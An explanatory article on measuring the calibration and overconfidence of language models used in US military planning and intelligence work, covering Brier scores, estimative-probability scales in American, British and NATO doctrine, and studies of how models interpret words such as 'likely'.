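# Calibration and Overconfidence of Language Models in Military Planning and Intelligence

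## What calibration means and where armed forces encounter it

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the forecaster's judgments prove true. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which it forecast an 80% chance of rain. Assessing calibration requires many judgments, because an 80% forecast is compatible with either rain or sunshine on a single day. A forecaster is overconfident when confidence exceeds accuracy on average, for instance if it rains on only 60 of those 100 days.

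The same test applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Since December 2025 the US Department of Defense has offered such models to its whole workforce, and the CIA has begun to draft intelligence with them. A staff officer who reads a model's prediction that the enemy "will probably withdraw north" needs to know how often such predictions are right. Few published measurements address this directly. Most of the evidence comes from general forecasting and question answering, and it may not apply to military work.

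### Scoring a set of probabilities

The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each judgment, write the outcome $o$ as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability $p$, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all $N$ judgments:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

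Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right gets 0, one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and one who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error removes any reason to exaggerate or hedge a forecast. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which simplifies to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

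Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of 100 judgments, and 70 of them prove true. Each of the 70 contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$, and each of the 30 misses contributes $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is $0.7 + 24.3 = 25$, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.25. Answering 50% every time would give the same score, because the model's overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of its accuracy.

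To see where a score comes from, one can split it into parts, as another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, did in 1973. Sort the judgments into groups that share a stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ judgments, all at probability $p_k$, of which a fraction $\bar{o}_k$ prove true; across all the judgments the fraction is $\bar{o}$. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

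Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability the model stated and the rate at which the events happened, averaged over the groups. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The formula measures it by how far the groups' actual rates spread out from the overall rate, and subtracts it because more discrimination is better. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is largest when half the events happen and shrinks as events become very common or very rare, so anyone comparing Brier scores from two different sets of questions should check this term first.

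In the example there is only one group, at 90%. The calibration error is $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$. Discrimination is zero because the model gave every question the same probability. Outcome uncertainty is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The sum, $0.04 - 0 + 0.21$, is again 0.25.

Machine-learning researchers often report a simpler figure, the expected calibration error or ECE. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of judgments, weighted by group size:

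$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert p_k-\bar{o}_k\rvert$$

Here that is 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and it is easier to explain to a commander than a squared quantity. It has weaknesses, though. The absolute value discards the sign, so an ECE of 0.20 could equally belong to a model that is too timid. It also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Imagine 50 judgments at 85%, all of which prove true, and 50 at 95%, of which 40 prove true. Lump them together as "80% to 100%" and the average confidence is 90%, the accuracy is 90%, and the ECE is zero. Keep them apart and each group is off by 15 points. (Murphy's split has a related limit: it is exact only when all the judgments in a group share the same probability.)

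Small samples can also mislead. If the model's 90% confidence had been well calibrated and the 100 judgments independent, the number correct would have varied around 90 with a standard deviation of 3, so 70 is far too low to be explained by chance. Seven correct out of ten would be weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

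### Why calibration alone is not enough

If insurgents attack a supply route on 10 out of every 100 days, the base rate of attacks, meaning how often they occur in a given period, is 10%. A model that forecasts a 10% chance of attack every morning is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error and an ECE of zero. But it can't help a commander choose which days to send a convoy, because it gives every day the same probability.

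A better model forecasts a 40% chance of attack on 20 of the days, and attacks follow on 8 of them. It forecasts 2.5% on the other 80 days, and attacks follow on 2. This model is perfectly calibrated too, but a commander who moves only on days with a 2.5% forecast runs a risk of one in forty instead of one in ten. The Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.0675, entirely because of better discrimination. An evaluation that reported only ECE would rate the two models equally.

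Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A model that gives 60% to everything that happens and 40% to everything that does not is badly underconfident, but an evaluator who noticed the pattern could change every 60 to 100 and every 40 to 0 and have a perfect forecaster. Evaluators can use past results to correct such calibration errors, at least as long as the future resembles the past. This kind of correction cannot help the model that gives 10% every morning, because replacing 10% with another number would still give every day the same forecast. An overconfident model that separates dangerous days from safe ones is therefore usually a better starting point than a calibrated model that does not, provided that somebody corrects its output before anyone acts on it.

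### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster publishes a probability. A language model usually does not, and the evaluator has to decide what to count as its confidence.

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. After the words "the bridge is", a model might put 40% on "intact", 25% on "standing" and 15% on "undamaged". All three words make much the same claim, and none of the figures is the probability that the bridge will carry a tank.

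The evaluator can instead ask the model how sure it is. The answer, such as "about 80%", is the model's stated confidence. The model generates it token by token, like any other text, so it is not guaranteed to match the token probabilities. Even when nobody asks, readers infer a level of certainty, called implied confidence, from the wording and format. A crisp numbered list of enemy positions, for example, conveys high implied confidence.

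Developers change all of these quantities after the initial training. In preference training, they adjust the model toward answers that human raters or a reward model prefer. A reward model is a second program that scores answers, often after learning from human ratings. If raters like assured answers better than hedged ones, the training will favor assured answers whether or not accuracy has improved to match.

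Access limits what an outsider can measure. Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's servers and receive text back. They cannot inspect the model itself, and the provider decides whether to return token probabilities with the text. A defense evaluator may well have only the model's written output to work with.

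### What defense and intelligence users do with the models

Military and intelligence organizations have their own forms for expressing judgments, and language models now write in them. An estimative term is a word such as "likely" that intelligence doctrine ties to a range of probabilities so that readers in different agencies understand it the same way. A course of action is one candidate plan that a military staff develops and compares with others, such as crossing at the northern ford tonight or waiting two days for bridging equipment. A running estimate is a staff section's continually updated assessment of the situation and of what its side can do, such as the logistics section's view of how long the fuel will last. Courses of action and running estimates contain many predictions but often give no probabilities.

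Military staff have their broadest contact with language models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models. It opened on December 9, 2025, with a version of Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but it was not added because the company would not drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. ChatGPT and Grok are cleared only for data up to the sensitive unclassified level.

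Many people use the portal, but the official figures are hard to reconcile. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Yet the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) counted just over 1.6 million people who had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months. Unless Michael included other tools, nearly everyone who had ever tried the portal would have had to use it daily. The cumulative figure had reached 1.7 million when ChatGPT was added, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. In late September, Graham (2026) reported an official claim of more than 2 million users in one week. Either the new models brought in several hundred thousand people within a month or the officials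 are counting different things.

Much of this use is paperwork. The department intends ChatGPT Mil, its version of the OpenAI product, for planning, policy, logistics and administration, as ExecutiveGov reported, and poor calibration does little harm when a model fills out a travel form. But paperwork can also involve predictions. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave an example at a conference in November 2026 in which a user gives a model access to maintenance, supply and deployment data and asks which units are most likely to face readiness problems in the next 60 days. Lee was worried about secrecy, since the answer could be more sensitive than any document it drew on, but the answer is also a forecast that an evaluator could score two months later. At the same event, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an agent (a model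 that carries out a series of steps with software tools) that cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, which his team built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the preparation of spot reports from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives those time savings but no error rates.

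The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. It is a command-and-control platform that the software company Palantir builds around a shared map of the battlefield. All US combatant commands use it for intelligence and operations, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Maven uses language models as well as the computer vision it is better known for, which draws boxes around vehicles in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that language models can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and develop possible courses of action, and can look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision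 detections. Calibration is especially hard for judgments about an adversary's intentions.

Claude has been the language model inside Maven, including during the 2026 air campaign against Iran. A commentary in War on the Rocks credits Central Command with using Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign that reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. CSIS says only that Maven as a whole helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day and that, according to press reports, Claude was used through Maven during the war. The CSIS account is safer to rely on because Maven also contains a separate algorithm that ranks aircraft and weapons for a strike, and outsiders cannot tell what each component contributed. Neither account gives a probability that Claude attached to any target, so the campaign is evidence that commanders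 use these models at high tempo but does not show how well calibrated the models are.

Intelligence agencies have moved toward using AI for finished analysis. On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, paraphrasing Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said it was written without human involvement and "may be" the first of its kind. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which covered Ellis's speech directly, used neither description. None of the three articles identifies the model, the report's subject or the checks it went through, so "autonomous" could cover anything from a summary of foreign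 broadcasts to a judgment about a foreign leader's plans.

Ellis's plans for analysts are more concrete and more relevant to calibration. He said AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms will "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, although they "won't do the thinking". But a key judgment states how likely something is, so an analyst who accepts an AI draft also accepts its choice between "likely" and "almost certainly". The agency seems aware of this problem. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Ellis has asked what level of confidence should accompany machine-generated insights. But the agency will not wait for an answer before adopting AI. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a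 risk-free approach."

The Pentagon's schedule for adopting new models makes their calibration particularly hard to test. Its January 2026 strategy requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks. Building a record of forecasts takes longer than that, because evaluators must wait to see whether the predicted events happen. They can use past events instead, but the model may have been trained on accounts of them. The Pentagon also has few staff for such work. In February 2026, its office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to an October 14 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, summarized in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

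### Three failures that people confuse

Commentators tend to blame "the AI" for errors involving these systems, whether the error is a wrong answer, a wrong answer that the model gave with high confidence, or a user's excessive trust in the model's output. These failures have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A wrong answer is a failure of accuracy, but not necessarily of calibration. According to War on the Rocks, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figure is old and concerns computer vision rather than language models. Even with 60% accuracy, which is poor, Maven would have been perfectly calibrated if it had attached 60% confidence to each identification, and its users would have known how often to expect errors.

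A single wrong answer given with high confidence is weak evidence of overconfidence, because one in ten of a calibrated model's 90% judgments should turn out wrong. A model whose 90% judgments never failed would be underconfident. Overconfidence has to be shown by a pattern across many judgments, except that one miss refutes a stated 100%. In the worked example above, overconfidence harms a planner who acts only when the chance of success is at least 85%. That planner accepts all 100 judgments, expects 10 failures and gets 30. A more accurate model would reduce the failures, and so would the same model with calibrated probabilities, because the planner would then have declined to act.

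Trusting a model too much is a failure of the user, or of whoever trained the user and designed the interface. Researchers call the tendency to defer to a machine's output automation bias. It can do harm even when the model is well calibrated. An officer who treats a 70% estimate from such a model as certain will be wrong three times in ten, and adjusting the model won't help. Conversely, the overconfident model in the example does no harm to an experienced officer who reads every 90% as 70%. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognize when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate. That is a matter for training and doctrine, and an evaluator tests it by watching people work, for instance by counting how often they accept outputs the experimenter knows to be false.

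In practice, one failure can lead to another. War on the Rocks warns that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite operators to defer to them; in other words, implied confidence produces excess trust. It also warns that operators who have learned to distrust a system will bypass it in the field, even when it is right. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report about a Chinese ship. To determine which failure occurred in an incident like this, investigators need the model's output at the time, the confidence it stated or implied, and a record of what its readers did next. To establish overconfidence, they also need the model's other judgments, including all those that caused no trouble.

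## Turning estimative words into numbers that can be tested

Intelligence analysts usually express likelihood in words, which an evaluator cannot score until someone assigns them probabilities. Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, ran into this problem in March 1951, just after the board issued an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

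If 65% was the right figure, a reader who misunderstood the phrase as 20% worsened their expected Brier score by $(0.20-0.65)^2$, or about 0.20, even if the analysis had no faults. That increase alone is nearly as large as the total score of 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to tie the words to odds. They first assigned a figure to each of eleven phrases, but dropped the scheme because its distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their second attempt started from the odds and had five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. They also ruled that writers must never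 modify the word, which would have kept "serious possibility" out of the Yugoslav estimate.

Some colleagues laughed at the chart and others argued against it. One accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". Kent called these opponents "poets" and sided with the "mathematicians", but he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He also conceded that the poets had a strong point, because many readers are poets too and may misunderstand even a writer who chooses every term with care. Readers who have never seen an official scale can misread its terms in the same way.

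### The American, British and NATO scales

Governments have since adopted the kind of scale that Kent could not get his colleagues to accept. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the US scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015, with later technical amendments). ICD 203 offers two sets of terms for the same seven probability ranges, and an analyst who mixes the sets must add a disclaimer. British analysts use the probability yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

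The ratification draft of AJP-2.1, NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures, gives five probability ranges for estimative words. A standards catalogue lists a published version of AJP-2.1, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), as inactive, so an evaluator should confirm the ranges in the current edition.

The rows below line up terms with similar wording. The probabilities often do not match.

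| United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: ≈95% to <100% | no separate term |
| very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: ≈80% to ≈90% | highly likely: more than 90% |
| likely, probable: 55–80% | likely, probable: ≈55% to ≈75% | likely: 60–90% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | no term | even chance: 40–60% |
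| no separate term | realistic possibility: ≈40% to <50% | no separate term |
| unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: ≈25% to ≈35% | unlikely: 10–40% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: ≈10% to ≈20% | highly unlikely: less than 10% |
| almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | remote chance: >0% to ≈5% | no separate term |

A judgment of 85% is "very likely" in the American table, "highly likely" in the British one, "likely" in NATO's and "probable" on Kent's chart. Suppose a British analyst puts the chance that an enemy brigade will withdraw at 85% and writes "highly likely". If a staff officer pastes the sentence into a NATO report, readers who look the phrase up will find "more than 90%". If the officer correctly changes the phrase to "likely", an American using ICD 203 will take it to mean 55% to 80%. A commander who needs at least an 85% chance before moving would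 therefore move on the first reading and wait on the second, although the analyst's estimate has not changed.

Officers cannot always translate an ally's estimative term by looking it up. The British "highly likely" fits inside NATO's "likely", so it can be converted directly. The American "very likely" runs from 80% to 95% and crosses NATO's boundary at 90%, so choosing the NATO term requires knowing the number behind the word. Evaluators can use these terms as a simple test for any model that merges allied reports. They can label a "highly likely" judgment as British, ask for a NATO version, and count how often the model writes "likely". If they label a "very likely" judgment as American, the model should ask for the number.

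Some terms have no counterpart on other scales. "Realistic possibility" is a British phrase, familiar to the public because Defence Intelligence, the UK's military intelligence organization, uses it in published assessments of the war in Ukraine. It breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possibility", although the official range removes most of the ambiguity for readers who know it. Part of that range is "unlikely" on the American scale and the rest is a "roughly even chance"; on NATO's scale, all of it is an "even chance". British analysts have no term for an even chance, so one who believes the odds are exactly 50% has to choose a term for lower or higher odds. NATO analysts have no term stronger than "highly likely", so their readers cannot tell whether an analyst means 92% or 99%.

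The British ranges are also separated by gaps of about five points: 5% to 10%, 20% to 25%, 35% to 40%, 50% to 55%, 75% to 80% and 90% to 95%. Together the gaps leave 30 points of the scale without a term, although the "≈" at most of the edges suggests that the ranges are approximate. The gaps also keep neighboring terms from meeting at a sharp line that the evidence could not justify. Kent's chart had a similar gap between 12% and 20%. The American ranges touch instead, so a judgment of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". Analysts can work with either arrangement, but a scoring program needs a rule for assigning terms. To convert a model's 78% into a British term, for example, an evaluator has to decide beforehand where to divide the gap between 75% and 80%, and the midpoint, 77.5%, is the natural place.

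### Testing a term against its range

An estimative term with an official probability range can be tested as a forecast. To test how a model uses such terms, the evaluator names the standard in the prompt, includes its table of terms and ranges, and tells the model to use exactly one of those terms for each judgment. ICD 203 has two sets of terms, so the prompt should specify one. It should also exclude phrases such as "high confidence", which ODNI bars from any sentence that states a likelihood. Each judgment also needs a definite event and a deadline, so that two people who check it later will agree on whether it came true. ODNI asks analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly so that reviewers can assess accuracy.

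Models will not always comply, and some answers will contain "could", "may" or "might", which Kent grouped with "possible" because they convey no odds. According to the UK government, British standards require analysts to explain any probability wording from outside the yardstick, but a model may not. The evaluator should not guess a number for such answers or quietly discard them, because a model might use "could" on exactly the questions it would have got wrong. The published result should include the share of untestable answers.

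The evaluator then groups the remaining judgments by term and compares the fraction that came true with the official range. Suppose a model makes 40 "very likely" judgments under ICD 203 and 26 of them come true. That is 65%, well below the range of 80% to 95%. To see whether bad luck could explain the shortfall, the evaluator assumes the lowest true rate that the range allows, 80%, and works out how often 40 independent judgments would produce 26 successes or fewer:

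$$P(X \le 26) = \sum_{k=0}^{26}\binom{40}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{40-k} \approx 0.019$$

Even if the true rate were 80%, the bottom of ICD 203's range for "very likely", a result this low would have only about a 2% chance of occurring. At 87.5%, the middle of the range, the chance would be about 0.02%. Overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck, and readers of this model's estimates would do better to treat its "very likely" as ICD 203's "likely".

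A smaller shortfall would be weak evidence of overconfidence. If 31 of the 40 judgments had come true, the observed rate of 77.5% would have been below the range, but a model with a true rate of 80% would have 31 or fewer come true about 41% of the time. Forty judgments are also too few to reliably detect moderate overconfidence. At the conventional 5% threshold, a model fails the test only if 27 or fewer come true, so a model whose "very likely" judgments come true 70% of the time would fail only about 42% of the time. With 100 judgments, the same model would fail about 70% of the time.

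An evaluator who tests all seven terms at the 5% threshold has up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model is well calibrated. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the 40 judgments as independent. Forty judgments about the same offensive may provide no more evidence than a handful about separate campaigns, because an unexpected ceasefire could falsify a dozen of them at once. The 2% figure would then make the evidence look stronger than it is.

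The choice of yardstick also affects whether a model passes. If the same model had used NATO's table and called those 40 events "likely", its 65% success rate would have fallen within the table's range of 60% to 90%. Wide ranges are easier to satisfy, so pass rates from different yardsticks are not comparable. A model can also pass by calling everything "likely" if about two-thirds of the events in the question set happen. Evaluators can detect this by reporting how often the model used each term and whether events happened more often as the terms became stronger, which tests discrimination.

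### What models take the words to mean

When a prompt doesn't define the probabilities that estimative words stand for, the model has to rely on the meanings it learned in training. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested those meanings for 17 expressions. They placed each expression in short passages, asked several models what probability it conveyed, and compared the answers with a social media survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the expressions and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely" and "we doubt". Differences were not significant for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even". GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the more capable model,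 so a model that improves on other tasks will not necessarily interpret these words more as people do.

*npj Complexity* has since published this work, according to co-author Mayank Kejriwal in Fortune (2026). The headline of USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reduces the finding to chatbots using "likely" for 80% while humans take it to mean 65%. Under ICD 203, 65% is well inside the range for "likely", but 80% is on the boundary with "very likely".

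Prompting in Chinese instead of English made little difference for most expressions but a large difference for a few. The median for "we doubt", which Kent had listed as a synonym for "probably not", moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 points in GPT-4. An agency that uses a model on foreign-language reports should therefore test each language separately.

Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in the other direction, from data to words, which is closer to what an analyst does. In one question, they gave the model the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of which were below 99, and asked how likely another specimen from the same population was to be below 99. The options ranged from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of the study's measures of consistency but fell well short of perfect on most of them. In some series of questions, it kept choosing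 the same term as the probability rose. Asking it to reason step by step significantly improved its score on only one measure.

Those models are now several generations old. In August 2026, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. Each model was given each expression on its own ten times and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. A second version of the prompt also asked for an explanation. The paper compared the models' answers with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 earlier studies. The models' averages put the expressions in the same order as people do and nearly matched the human averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest discrepancy was on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models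 also disagreed with one another most on this word. People were split on it too, some answering near zero and others near fifty, which supports Kent's decision to keep it out of any statement of odds.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did, for both positive and negative words. The evidence that this gap is larger for negative terms such as "unlikely" and "improbable" is weak, although the abstract reports a systematic divergence on them. Across the 19 models, the gap averaged 2.1 points more for negative terms than for positive ones. This difference had borderline statistical significance, and it was not significant when the models explained their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive rather than established. Any upward shift on negative words still matters in a warning, because a reader told that an ambush is "unlikely"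 may infer a smaller chance than the model assigns to the word.

For intelligence work, however, the general public may be the wrong standard, and the relevant comparison is with the scale the agency uses. In the human data, the average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, compared with about 96% for the models and 100% for the midpoints of the two ICD 203 ranges (67.5% and 32.5%). On this pair of words, the models are therefore closer than ordinary readers to the symmetry of the official American scale. The sum alone does not show that either word is in the right place, but a model that departs from popular usage is not necessarily wrong.

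Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They drew a number at random, asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe that probability, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the average distance between the two numbers over 150 trials. A model that always answered 50 would have an expected error of 25 points. The error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, had errors above 25 points. Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

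Some round-trip error is unavoidable, because a few words have to cover the whole scale. Imagine a perfectly consistent user of ICD 203 who replaces each number with its term and then reads the term as the midpoint of its range. A number drawn at random from a range of width $w$ is $w/4$ from the midpoint on average. Weighting each of the seven ranges by its width, and extending the outer two to 0 and 100, gives an average error of

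$$\frac{5^2+15^2+25^2+10^2+25^2+15^2+5^2}{4 \times 100} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation for NATO's five ranges gives 6.0, so the best models lose about as little in the round trip as a perfect user of an official scale would. Small models can lose several times as much, and a unit without a secure connection might run one on its own hardware. The unit could run the test itself with a few hundred short queries.

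Averages can hide odd failures. Gemma4 8B, another small model, used about three different expressions in five attempts at the same number. When GPT-OSS-20B had to explain its answer for "almost certain", it once gave 1% because it estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur. An evaluator who reads a sample of the explanations will catch such mistakes.

All these words appeared in isolation and in a single style of prompt, whereas intelligence reports embed them in claims that a model may already treat as true or doubtful. Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they treat the accompanying statement as true. The effect was much larger in models than in humans. A model that summarizes another agency's report may therefore mix its own estimate into the agency's judgment.

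The studies also don't measure calibration, because they compare the number a model attaches to "likely" with the number people attach to it. A model could assign 80% to "likely" while its readers take the word to mean 65% and the events it calls "likely" happen 55% of the time. Finding that last figure requires counting outcomes for each term.

### Words, numbers or both

One remedy would be to have models write percentages instead of words. The UK government avoids percentages because, in its view, most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look overly precise. Some practitioners also object to official scales. A commentator in The Cipher Brief called ICD 203's seven-point scale restrictive and cumbersome, and recalled debates over "likely" and "very likely" in which the simpler word would have served the customer. The commentator also thought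 analysts "quite unlikely" to consult the scale, but clarified in brackets that this meant less than 30% of the time, which is a fair argument for using numbers.

Intelligence analysts have used numerical estimates before. According to a CIA account, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976. An estimate can also include a margin to show how precise it is. Kent attached one to every figure on his chart, and a model can do the same by writing "75%, give or take 10".

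An evaluator can test whether a particular model's precision is false by taking its percentages for questions with known outcomes, replacing each with the midpoint of the matching ICD 203 range, and recomputing the Brier score. If the score is no worse, the extra digits carried no useful information and the objection holds for that model. If the score gets worse, converting the percentages into words would lose useful information.

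Replacing each word with the midpoint of its range probably loses little accuracy. If the true probabilities are spread evenly across the 25-point range for "likely", replacing them all with 67.5% raises the expected Brier score by $0.25^2/12$, or about 0.005. The reader who took "serious possibility" to mean 20% when the right figure was 65% added about 0.20 to the expected score, roughly forty times as much. Estimative words therefore cause much larger errors when writer and reader attach different numbers to them than when both use the same scale. The width of a range still matters to a commander who needs a 70% chance of success, because "likely" covers probabilities above and below 70%.

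Official scales would be more useful if they matched what readers already understand the terms to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, noted that organizations' lexicons vary greatly and that few have been tested empirically. They developed evidence-based methods for standardizing the terms. The UK government says that research informed its yardstick and that the ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. ODNI makes no such claim for the American ranges in its directive.

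For most uses, it is sensible to ask the model for both a term and a percentage, as in "very likely (about 85%)". ODNI requires one of its terms for any expression of likelihood but does not forbid adding a percentage. American readers then get the term they expect, and allies get a figure that means the same under any yardstick. The evaluator can test the terms, compute a Brier score from the percentages, and count contradictions such as "likely (90%)", where the percentage falls outside the range ICD 203 assigns to the term. Asking for a percentage may change which term the model chooses, so the evaluator should also ask a sample of the questions without requesting one and compare the results. An agency that doesn't want percentages in its finished reports can log them for scoring and print only the terms.

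## Keeping likelihood, analytic confidence and source reliability apart

A phrase such as "very likely (about 85%)" gives the likelihood of an event but not the quality of the evidence for it. Intelligence reports use two other measures to describe that quality. Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgment is, given its sources and reasoning. Source reliability is a grade for how far readers can trust a source, regardless of the specific claim. If a deserter says that an enemy brigade is about to withdraw, the likelihood is the chance that it will withdraw, the reliability grade rates the deserter, and analytic confidence rates the analyst's judgment after weighing the deserter's word against the other evidence. A model that confuses these measures might call an event "almost certain" because a trusted source predicted it, even if the source was guessing.

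### How doctrine separates them

ODNI has one standard for describing sources and another for expressing uncertainty. The uncertainty standard covers the analyst's judgment of how likely an event is and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic behind the judgment, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they would write: "The brigade will probably withdraw. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one deserter."

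The rule that likelihood and confidence be stated separately began as a response to senior readers' confusion and frustration, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence officers. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance on it in 2013, and it became part of ICD 203 in 2015. But the directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have used different criteria. All of them put the quality of sourcing first, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The paper also noted an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate". An evaluator who asks a model for a confidence level therefore has to define the levels in the prompt, because otherwise there is no standard for judging an answer wrong.

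Source reliability has an older and more detailed scale, the Admiralty system, which NATO countries use to grade raw reports. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for its own credibility.

| Source | Reliability | Report | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fully reliable | 1 | other independent sources confirm it |
| B | reliable most of the time | 2 | probably true |
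| C | reliable to a fair degree | 3 | may be true |
| D | usually not reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | impossible to judge | 6 | impossible to judge |

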